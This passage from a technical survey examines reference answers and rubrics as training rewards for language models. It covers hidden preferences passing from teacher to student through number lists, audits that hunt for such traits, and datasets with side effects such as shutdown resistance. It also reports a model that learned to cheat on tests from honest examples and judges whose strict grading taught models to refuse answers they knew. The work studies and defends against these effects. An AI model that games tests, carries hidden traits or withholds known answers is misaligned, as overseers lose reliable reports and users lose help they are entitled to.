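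Opinions are harder to spot. Suppose a reference set contains 300 questions about taxes and public spending, and every reference describes the benefits of a proposal before its drawbacks. Each answer could be accurate and fair enough to pass review. A reviewer would notice the slant only by counting how many answers use that order, and a judge told to mark down content beyond the reference would help to reinforce the slant on all 300 questions. Reward models inherit different values from different base models, so references written by different models probably lean in different directions too. But an auditor can count the words and arguments in a reference set, which is easier than extracting a value from a network's weights.

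### Errors in the answer key

Readers can miss a visible mistake, particularly when the author knows more about the subject than they do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, along with their solutions. The best AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the right final answer to 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, the agent's answer was right in every case. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the researchers changed the key to accept the agents' choices.

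The researchers found these errors because the agent was good enough that its disagreement was worth investigating. If a weaker model had given the same answers, the researchers might have recorded those answers as ordinary failures.

Faulty answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six published benchmarks. The physicists repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter questions in CMT-Benchmark and discarded one. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark. These counts include vague questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. The physicists did not review the Humanity's Last Exam questions that the model had passed, so the second count gives little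 evidence about those. After the repairs and removals, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

Some of the other failures came from the scoring rule. One benchmark's answer key gives the tension in a rope as √6·P/18, where P is a weight. The model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but an automatic comparison of the two formulas gave it zero. Because the reference was correct, checking only the references would not have revealed this error.

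Both studies examined tests rather than training data, but developers use the same kind of question and answer key for RLVR, usually in much larger numbers and presumably with less expert attention to each.

The damage from a wrong answer key depends on whether the policy makes the same mistake. If no answer in a GRPO group matches the key, the error has no effect. But suppose seven answers are right and one contains the same slip as the key, such as a lost minus sign. The wrong answer is the only one accepted, so it gets a large advantage and training strongly reinforces the slip. Common slips are therefore more dangerous than rare ones. A reference writer from the same model family as the policy may be prone to the same slips, which would make such matches more likely.

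If the treaty reference had the wrong year, 1952, an overlap score would give 1 to an answer with 1952 and 0.87 to a correct one. The gap is small, but GRPO would still reinforce the false answer over the true one. A judge that relies on its reference, as the mathematics judges in ExpRL did, can also pass on the reference's errors. When a scoring rule depends on the stored text, mistakes in that text affect the scores just as corrections do.

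### How a preference can pass through numbers

An auditor with enough time and expertise could find all of these problems in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an influence that no amount of reading would reveal. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a language model, called the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats". They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
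2. A program discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, and use SFT to train it on thousands of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than it did before training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) quote one reply: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A person could read every list in the training data without finding a reason to expect this. Researchers have seen the same effect when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

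The instruction about cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for each digit. The change can't be detected in a single list, but SFT adjusts the student to match the pattern across thousands of lists. Since the student is a copy of the teacher, it can match the pattern by making roughly the same internal change that the instruction caused, and that change includes the liking for cats. A model with different weights would have to produce the digits in some other way, which need not involve cats.

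Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this argument. Madl (2026) explains in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that if the teacher and student started from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The proof doesn't establish how far the student will move.

The effect also occurs in a small image network. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some spare outputs that play no part in this training. A student that started with the same random weights then learns only to copy those spare outputs when both networks receive random noise as input. The student recognises digits with accuracy well above chance, even though it never trains on an image of a digit.

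This kind of transfer requires the reference writer and the policy to share a starting point, so the developer's choice of writer matters. Transfer was unlikely in the RLVRR experiments because the reference writer and the policies came from different developers. It would be a greater concern for a company that has one of its own models write references for another model built on the same base.

### Steering vectors or low-rank training

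Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations for the effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's internal numbers, called activations, with and without the instruction about the animal. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

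The researchers then replaced the instruction with this vector, and students trained on the resulting number lists still acquired the preference. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Training had also given the students a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the new behaviour.

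This account also helps predict which preferences will transfer to the student. Across 16 animals, preferences generally transferred more strongly when the vector had a larger effect on the original model's answers (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the answers, and the preference did not transfer. The account fits the need for teacher and student to share a starting model as well. A vector from one model helped that model predict its own number lists, but vectors from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

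Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each table of weights, formed by multiplying two thin tables whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

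The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and very high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that at certain ranks the student has too little capacity to learn the digit patterns separately, so it learns a solution that links them to the animal.

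The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen models come with a default opening instruction that gives the model's name and maker. One student trained with this instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tested the student without it could easily have missed the change.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns, and they too saw preferences transfer only under low-rank (LoRA) training. Still, calling the effect an artifact may understate it, because the small image network acquired its skill without LoRA, and some of the most reliable transfer occurred in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. But for open language models, the evidence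 suggests that full fine-tuning removes much of the risk.

### Looking for an unknown trait

The simplest audit, asking the student model about the suspected trait, can miss a problem because the student may have picked up a slightly different trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instructed teachers to prefer particular colours, cities or animals, then measured how much each possible answer gained in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher was told to prefer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise green more than emerald. The answer that gained most often belonged to the same group as the teacher's, so auditors should at least test related traits.

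Deleting sensitive words from the training signal doesn't always keep a student from learning them, either. Madl trained students on a teacher's outputs with a company's name removed from the training loss. The students' average probability for the name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier value. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of words that the network represents similarly to the name, and learning those words raised the name's probability too. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this did not require the teacher and students to start from the same model. It does require learning from the teacher's probabilities over many words, which contain more information than a written reference.

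An auditor could detect this change after training by scanning for words with unusually high probabilities, and correct it by editing the weights for the affected word. Madl found no such remedy for sycophancy. Even when words of agreement and correction were excluded from the loss, students acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with users, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. Agreeing with a user's false claim is a response to a situation, so it can't be identified from any single word.

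These audits look for a trait named in advance. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find unknown traits. They have the same teacher write datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset, and compare the changes in the weights. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should cause about the same change each time, while the changes from useful skills should vary from task to task.

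Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill dominates. In simplified form, the method divides each average by the variance of the changes across the datasets. This gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

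The researchers then exaggerate the direction they have found and read what the model writes. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exaggerated model brought up the hidden animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret it. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. That might not hold for a reference writer's habit of flattering users in a set of chat answers, where tone is part of the task.

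All of these audits need a model as well as the training data. If a developer publishes a reference set without weights, outsiders could test the set on a different open model, but a trait that passes only between related models might not appear.

### Harmless examples with broad effects

Data can also have side effects that depend on its meaning, even if every example looks innocent. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. A reviewer who checked the entries one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them, because the clue lies in what the names have in common. Other datasets in the same work gave models a political slant.

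*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model less honest. The company used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Each contained about 150 prompts with answers, and many looked as natural as real training data. When machine learning researchers were tested on 64 of these datasets, they correctly identified the behaviour a dataset would cause 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Larger models were not reliably better at this, but an overseer would benefit from having a model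 read the data too.

Most training data is probably easier to judge than this, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects would be hard to foresee. Bhalla and colleagues predicted most of the broad changes from an ordinary preference dataset. The 63% figure is better evidence of what a careful human reader can miss than of how often readers miss it.

Full fine-tuning offers less protection here than against subliminal learning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how flattery, unsafe advice and similar behaviours spread from the subject of the training data to other subjects. After a standard rescaling, the amount of spread rose linearly with the amount learned. For any pair of subjects, the line was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Developers therefore couldn't limit the spread by adjusting those settings without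 also limiting what the model learned. If the line holds more generally, developers could use a trial on a small model to anticipate the spread in a large one.

Sometimes the problem is in the reasoning that precedes a harmless final answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result. The model could pass that test only by cheating, for instance by writing a special case for it. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it did so 28% of the time.

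They then kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 of them with the instruction to cheat removed. The model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than before training. When they left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell. This is probably because half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the model always chose an honest solution in the end. Without the instruction, this focus on the tests looked like the model's normal way of approaching a problem.

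Among other models, the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in, so subliminal learning alone can't explain the result. The post reports no test with the reasoning deleted, which would have shown whether the honest solutions are safe by themselves.

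Training usually uses a reference output to score only the final answer, but GRPO reinforces everything the policy wrote before a high-scoring answer, including any reasoning about cheating. An auditor could therefore confirm that every reference is correct and every reward deserved without knowing what reasoning the rewards had reinforced.

### When the references only score answers

Most of this evidence comes from SFT. In reinforcement learning, a reference usually affects the policy only through the scores given to the policy's own answers. Two studies show that scores can also transmit a hidden trait, although in both studies the scoring model had the trait itself.

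Magistrali and colleagues had an ordinary Qwen model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model then scored each list:

score = log-probability with the instruction "You love cats" − log-probability with a neutral instruction

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one. The model that wrote the lists had no unusual preference for cats, so the only trace of the trait was in which list was labeled preferred. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected lists, it was 7.9 points lower. SFT on the preferred lists alone raised it by only 0.9 points. Results varied between animals and were weakest for pandas.

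Subtracting the neutral score isolated the hidden preference from everything else that affects a list's probability. Real judges don't subtract a neutral score, so *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's full score to train small Llama and Qwen models with GRPO. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for some animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to each list. A paired run used a judge that preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from the other effects of training.

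The researchers found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but it was small, typically making the judge's animal about 7% more likely, relative to the other animal, than in the paired run. The students' sampled answers changed in only two settings, possibly by chance. Even so, it seems clear that the transfer came from the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. When the researchers removed just that part in two settings, the transfer disappeared, although the policy changed as much as before.

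Kim and Choi also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, though no such answers appeared in the students' lists. After 80 steps, the student had moved towards the judge's preference in four of twelve settings and away from it in two. In forced choices about its own manner, the student shifted by at most one percentage point. These results are not alarming, but the training was short, and a real judge scores prose, where a preference for rudeness has more obvious ways to affect the ranking.

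Judges built on other models gave no detectable transfer. Their scores for the lists also depended on their preferred animal, but the lists they favoured were not the ones that would shift this particular student's preference. Using a judge from a different model family therefore looks like a sensible precaution. Shi and colleagues instead had each model judge its own answers, though their judges had no planted trait and saw a reference from another developer's model.

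No published experiment seems to have tested the most relevant case for readable targets, in which a model with a hidden trait writes the references and a fixed rule such as BLEU scores the answers. There is reason to expect some transfer, because the writing model's choice of words affects every BLEU score, so its statistical habits enter the reward. Kim and Choi also found that the order of the scores within a group was enough to carry a preference, and GRPO preserves that order whatever the scoring rule.

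Rewards based on a reference may also transfer less of its bias than SFT does, because they can reinforce only patterns that already occur in the policy's own samples. In ordinary prose, most of the overlap between a sample and the reference comes from their shared subject, which might mask a faint preference. In Kim and Choi's runs, however, the preference accounted for at most 4% of the judges' total effect and still came through. RLVRR should leave even less room for such a preference, since its content score uses only keywords.

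Likelihood rewards probably pass on more of the reference writer's habits, because some of these rewards are close to SFT on the references. Many training recipes also begin with SFT on the same references. With those recipes, the model could pick up a hidden trait before scoring starts, regardless of the scoring rule.

The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could have a copy of the policy's starting model write two sets of references, one with a hidden preference for cats and one without, remove anything that mentions animals, and train a policy on each set with BLEU. They could then repeat the comparison with references from an unrelated model. Until then, developers can reduce the risk by using references written by a model from a different family than the policy. This would not prevent side effects like those of the bird names, since many of the datasets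 Ye and colleagues collected affected models from several families.

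## Prompts and qualities that the references do not cover

Gaps in a reference set are harder to notice than biased or mistaken references, which somebody might catch by reading them. The set usually has one answer to a question that has many good ones, and no answer to most of the questions people will later ask. It may have only a handful of examples on a rare subject, and its answers are only as good as its writers could make them.

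### One stored answer where many are good

Suppose someone asks which train to catch, and two trains would be equally good. The only reference is "Take the 9:10 from platform 2". The simplified BLEU that counts one- and two-word sequences gives 0.52 to the other good answer, "Take the 9:40 from platform 5", and 0.82 to "Take the 9:10 from platform 5", which gives the wrong platform.

Adding the second good answer as another reference raises its score to 1, but also raises the wrong answer's score to 1, because every word and pair of words in the wrong answer now occurs in one reference or the other. Full BLEU, which uses sequences of up to four words, still gives the wrong answer 0.90. The keyword method of Jiang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it picks the best-matching reference separately for each key point. If the time and the platform are separate key points, the wrong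 answer gets full marks for content. Picking one reference for the whole answer would cut its score to 0.5.

Extra references have helped less in training than one might expect. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed better with human choices when it used five references instead of one. But when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with five references each, the model averaged 44.2 on their benchmarks. With one set of references at a time, it averaged 45.3 for the Tulu 3 set and between 34.6 and 42.9 for the other four. Using several references seems to protect against a bad choice of writer, which is useful when nobody knows in advance whose references will train well. When Jiang and colleagues cut their three references to one, the average score fell by only 0.4 points, and most of that loss came from one benchmark of formatting instructions.

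A single reference answer should work worst for creative writing, since two good stories may have nothing in common. Chang and colleagues tested this on the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

| Base model | Before training | SFT, one pass | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2 | 54.1 | 61.5 | 58.4 |
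| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.4 |

BLEU did about as well as the reward model on the first model, three points worse on the second and three points better on the third. These results show no sign that matching one reference ruins creative work. However, an LLM judge graded only one answer to each request, so a model that gave every user much the same pleasant story could still do well.

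Jiang and colleagues came closer to measuring variety. They sampled five answers to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much those answers overlap, so a lower score means more variety. The model trained on keywords and style checks scored 24.0, the one trained on a preference model 23.9, and the official chat version of the same model 23.7. Taking the best of five answers rather than a single answer raised the benchmark average by about two points for both trained models. They conclude that their method enhances diversity relative to other rewards, but these figures show only that it did no worse than a preference model. Self-BLEU also measures overlap in wording rather than ideas, so five differently worded poems about the sea could still score as varied.

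Another remedy is to store requirements instead of a reference answer. For web applications, where thousands of different programs could satisfy the same request, Jin and colleagues wrote rubrics that describe behaviour. Some items specify what the page must show when it loads, and others specify how it must respond to the user, such as by opening a panel after a click. Any program that behaves correctly can earn full marks. The check is indirect, however, because the judge infers the behaviour from the source code.

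### Prompts with no reference

A preference model can score an answer to any prompt, but BLEU, a keyword check and a reference-guided judge all need a reference. If a prompt has none, developers have to drop it, obtain a reference or use a different kind of reward.

References are cheap if developers know the prompts in advance and a model can answer them well. Chang and colleagues paid about $352 for extra references from several models for a pool of 50,000 prompts, or less than a cent per prompt. They trained on only 5,000 of those prompts but needed references for the whole pool to choose the hardest ones by BLEU score. References would cost far more for questions that models answer badly, since an expert would have to write or check the answers.

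No set of references can cover everything users will ask, so much depends on how well training carries over to new prompts. Jiang and colleagues compared their models' answers with references on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones, scoring similarity in meaning on a scale with a maximum of 1. For the model trained with keyword rewards, similarity fell from 0.84 on the training prompts to 0.78 on the new ones. For the SFT model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Training also carried over between mathematics and open-ended tasks. A small Qwen model trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts improved from 46.1 to 49.8 on mathematics, and one trained on 10,000 mathematics problems improved from 9.6 to 22.6 on open-ended tasks. A model trained on 5,000 of each did as well on mathematics as the one trained only on mathematics, and nearly as well on open-ended tasks as the one trained only on open-ended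 prompts (30.7 against 31.1). A modest number of examples in each area may therefore help more than a large number in one.

Gains on one kind of prompt do not always carry over to others. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. In one experiment, they trained only on questions about scientific literature, for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. On a benchmark of similar questions, the score rose from 73.4 to between 80.6 and 83.2, depending on the rubric. When the three rubrics were compared on three other benchmarks, scores fell in eight of the nine cases, by up to 3.6 points. The final model, which was trained for much longer on a broader set of prompts, improved on all four benchmarks.

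That experiment also tested a single general rubric that could cover every prompt. Training with it left the average almost unchanged (54.8, from 54.7 before training). Training with rubrics that a language model wrote for each prompt after a web search raised the average to 56.7. The search matters because the model may otherwise lack the information needed to specify a good answer to an obscure question. For prompts with no reference, these search-based rubrics are probably the best readable substitute so far, although nobody will have checked the search results either.

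When none of this is practical, a preference model is still useful, although much of the reward that Wang and colleagues' policies gained on unfamiliar prompts did not reflect better responses.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

A subject can appear in the training set and still be at risk if it appears only a few times. The best evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run trained the model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward only if the model was right more than half the time.

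The graders included the answer key and several LLM judges that saw no reference. Such a judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct and accepts the answer if that probability is above a threshold chosen by developers. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the models barely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Three of the four judges they compared at this setting needed a threshold of 0.97 or more.

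One dataset of 750 questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" because the 0.96 probability it gave that answer of being correct was below its threshold. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on 187 other questions about former-state capitals that Llama had answered correctly before training. It responded "I don't know" to 98% of them, including the one about the Roman Empire, which it had previously answered correctly in all 32 attempts. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day countries.

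| Grader used in training | Qwen: known capitals refused | Llama: known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge shown the reference, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge without reference, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Same judge, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Same judge, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
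| The model's own vote | 9% | 11% |

To establish the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it had known when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. Qwen was less sensitive, refusing 15%, 41% and 76%. In a more lenient version, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key, switching the twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

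GRPO helps explain why so few verdicts have such a large effect. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers say "Rome", the judge rejects them all, and the eighth says "I don't know". The abstention earns half a point, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as it would be for a full point. Each "Rome" gets −0.38. Llama then seems to have learned a rule about former states in general, and it went further than its judge. Its students refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted.

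The models could still produce the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused. Ordinary monitoring would have missed the loss, because models trained with strict judges withheld about as many known answers overall as models trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges had low confidence in the same answers. The problem also extended to new questions of the form "In what country is X?" Llama models trained with strict judges refused 83% of those that the untrained model had answered confidently, compared with 3% for models trained with the answer key.

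### What the capitals study implies for references

A correct reference can protect a rare category by preventing false rejections, but only if it determines the judge's verdict. When Yue and Vance showed the reference to the Qwen judge but still made it accept only 35% of answers, Llama refused to name about seven in ten of the former-state capitals it could previously name. An auditor who checked only that every reference was correct could have missed this.

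Answer keys can themselves cause false rejections. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the key compares an answer with a few short strings. It rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and earned slightly less true reward than before training. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything. Adding acceptable answers to the key might have prevented this, which is another reason to use several references per prompt.

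The study doesn't show what happens when a category has no references at all, because the former-state questions were in the training set throughout and the faults were in the verdicts on them. It also covers only answers of a few words from fairly small models. In one attempt at a different task, deciding when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance leave open whether the effect occurs in longer answers.

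They also tested a low-compute substitute for references and judges. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, the majority answer becomes the key; otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. This takes 24,000 short answers, compared with up to 30,720 judge calls in a normal run. Averaged over both models and three datasets, it earned 0.2 points less true reward than the answer key, well within the margin of error.

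Training on the model's own vote works because little of a grader's factual knowledge carries over to new questions in this setting. Training with the answer key, Sonnet or a judge with the reference led to about one more correct answer in a hundred than training on the vote. The vote fails when a model is confidently wrong. For Qwen on one dataset, answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and training on them scored 3.4 points lower than training on the key. Developers therefore need a small set of checked answers to choose the cutoff. References still had some value, since Sonnet and the judge with the reference earned two to three points more than the vote on average.

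As a more general precaution, developers can collect answers that the model gives consistently before training, have the grader score them, and count the rejections for each kind of question. If the grader rejects most answers to one kind of question, the trained model will probably stop giving them. After training, developers should also count refusals for each kind of question.

### When the policy outgrows its references

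A rule that rewards similarity to a reference gives its highest score to a copy, so it penalizes an answer for differing from the reference even when the difference is an improvement. In the earlier example, adding three true words about the treaty lowered an answer's BLEU score. With a fixed rubric, the policy can learn nothing more from a prompt once every sampled answer meets all the criteria.

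This problem grows as models improve. Chandra and colleagues found in 2026 that an AI agent's answers exposed errors in solutions written by specialists in theoretical physics. A policy trained on the uncorrected solutions would have lost reward for correct answers. Weaker references can also limit a policy before it reaches their level. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama3-70B as the writer of their references, keywords and checks, their method's average score fell from 31.1 to 28.9, and SFT's fell by a similar amount.

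A policy can still outperform the model that wrote its examples, as Shao and colleagues show. They first trained their model by SFT on 16,000 examples that GPT-5 had written using a similar search procedure, then applied reinforcement learning with rubrics. The table compares the resulting model with GPT-5 on four benchmarks of long research answers.

| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
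|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the researchers' search tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter model after SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5 with its own search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 |

Even before reinforcement learning, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5 outscored it on three of four benchmarks when GPT-5 used the researchers' tools. This may be because the researchers had discarded examples with formatting errors, so the small model learned from outputs that were better than GPT-5's average. Reinforcement learning then widened the lead. When GPT-5 used its own search instead, it still beat the final model on three of the four benchmarks.

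In the main run, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller OpenAI model did the grading. To find out whether the improvement depended on these stronger models, Shao and colleagues repeated 1,000 training steps with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, in both roles. They report a gain of 4.4 points over SFT, versus 5.7 when the OpenAI models filled those roles. The paper gives the SFT average as 53.9, but the four SFT scores average 54.5, so the corrected gains are about 3.9 and 5.1.

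Most of the 3.9 points came from ScholarQA, which rose by 13.0. The other three benchmarks rose by 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1. ScholarQA grades citations as well as content, so the policy may have improved more at presenting evidence than at finding or understanding it. Still, this is a sign that a model can help write a target that it then learns from, perhaps because comparing several finished answers is easier than writing the best one.

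### Rubrics that change during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) starts with an example of a fixed rubric failing to distinguish a better answer from a worse one. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, even though one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

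Their method adds criteria while training runs:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more.
2. A language model compares them in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric ignores.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the original criteria and the new ones together, and GRPO updates the policy.

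Rezaei and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

size of the error in the update ≤ S · (sum of the missing weights)

where S depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its own weights. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the bound is 5S, and adding the first lowers it to 2S. This is only an upper limit. A missing criterion that every answer meets does no harm, for example. The argument also assumes that the judge is accurate and that each added criterion belongs to the true reward, and a false criterion could make the update worse.

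The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two sets of human-written rubrics, one for general requests and one for science and mathematics. Adding criteria during training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the first gain. Arena-Hard rose from 52.4% to 56.5%, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. On test prompts graded only with the original human criteria, scores rose by a little over two points in both domains.

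Comparing pairs of answers was important to the method. The AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1% when the language model wrote new criteria from one answer at a time. It was 44.4%, lower than with the human rubrics alone, when the researchers instead added one fixed list of general requirements to every rubric. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality and the handling of uncertainty. Some penalised answers for listing too much, which rubrics tend to encourage when they consist mostly of things to include.

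Shao and colleagues use two lists of criteria. One is a permanent rubric, which a language model usually writes from search results before training. The other changes at every step. A language model reads the policy's latest answers and the material the policy found, then writes criteria that reward new strengths or penalise new faults. For example, if the policy starts copying web pages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise that. The program then deletes changing criteria on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those that best separate the answers. Adding the changing criteria raised scores by up to two points over the permanent rubric alone, and the advantage grew as training went on.

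### Why a moving target is harder to audit

Developers can't review criteria before training if those criteria are generated during it. Rezaei and colleagues' general set has 1,500 training prompts with about 15,500 human-written criteria. Three passes over the prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, would add roughly 36,000 more. Anyone can read these afterwards, but by then the policy has already learned from them.

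Changing the criteria during training also makes the reward an unreliable measure of progress. An answer that meets six of eight equally weighted criteria scores 0.75. If the program then deletes four criteria that every answer meets, the same answer meets two of four and scores 0.5. A falling reward could therefore mean that the policy has got worse or that the rubric has got harder, and reproducing an old score requires the exact list of criteria from that step.

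Deleting criteria can also remove a safeguard. If every answer includes a needed warning, the criterion for it gives them all the same score, so it has no effect on the update and the program drops it. If the policy later stops giving the warning, no criterion will penalise the change until the language model writes a new one. Such requirements belong in the permanent list, which is short enough for people to read before training.

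New criteria can also inherit the policy's blind spots. Rezaei and colleagues instruct the language model to base each criterion on one of the answers rather than on its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, but comparing two answers can't reveal a mistake that all the answers share. The method of Shao and colleagues has some protection because it uses web search, and the results may contradict the shared mistake.

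Overseers can keep some control by logging each criterion with its training step and saving a fixed set of human-written rubrics for testing, as Rezaei and colleagues did. A rising score on that fixed set is much better evidence of improvement than a rising reward whose definition keeps changing. Rubrics that change during training may well be worth these drawbacks when the policy has nothing left to learn from a fixed list, but they lose part of what made written criteria attractive to auditors.

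### Tasks of many steps

For an agent that searches, reads and uses tools, a complete reference would be a full sequence of actions. Two competent researchers rarely type the same queries or open the same pages, and search results change from week to week. Comparing the agent's search word by word with a stored one would mostly penalise harmless differences.

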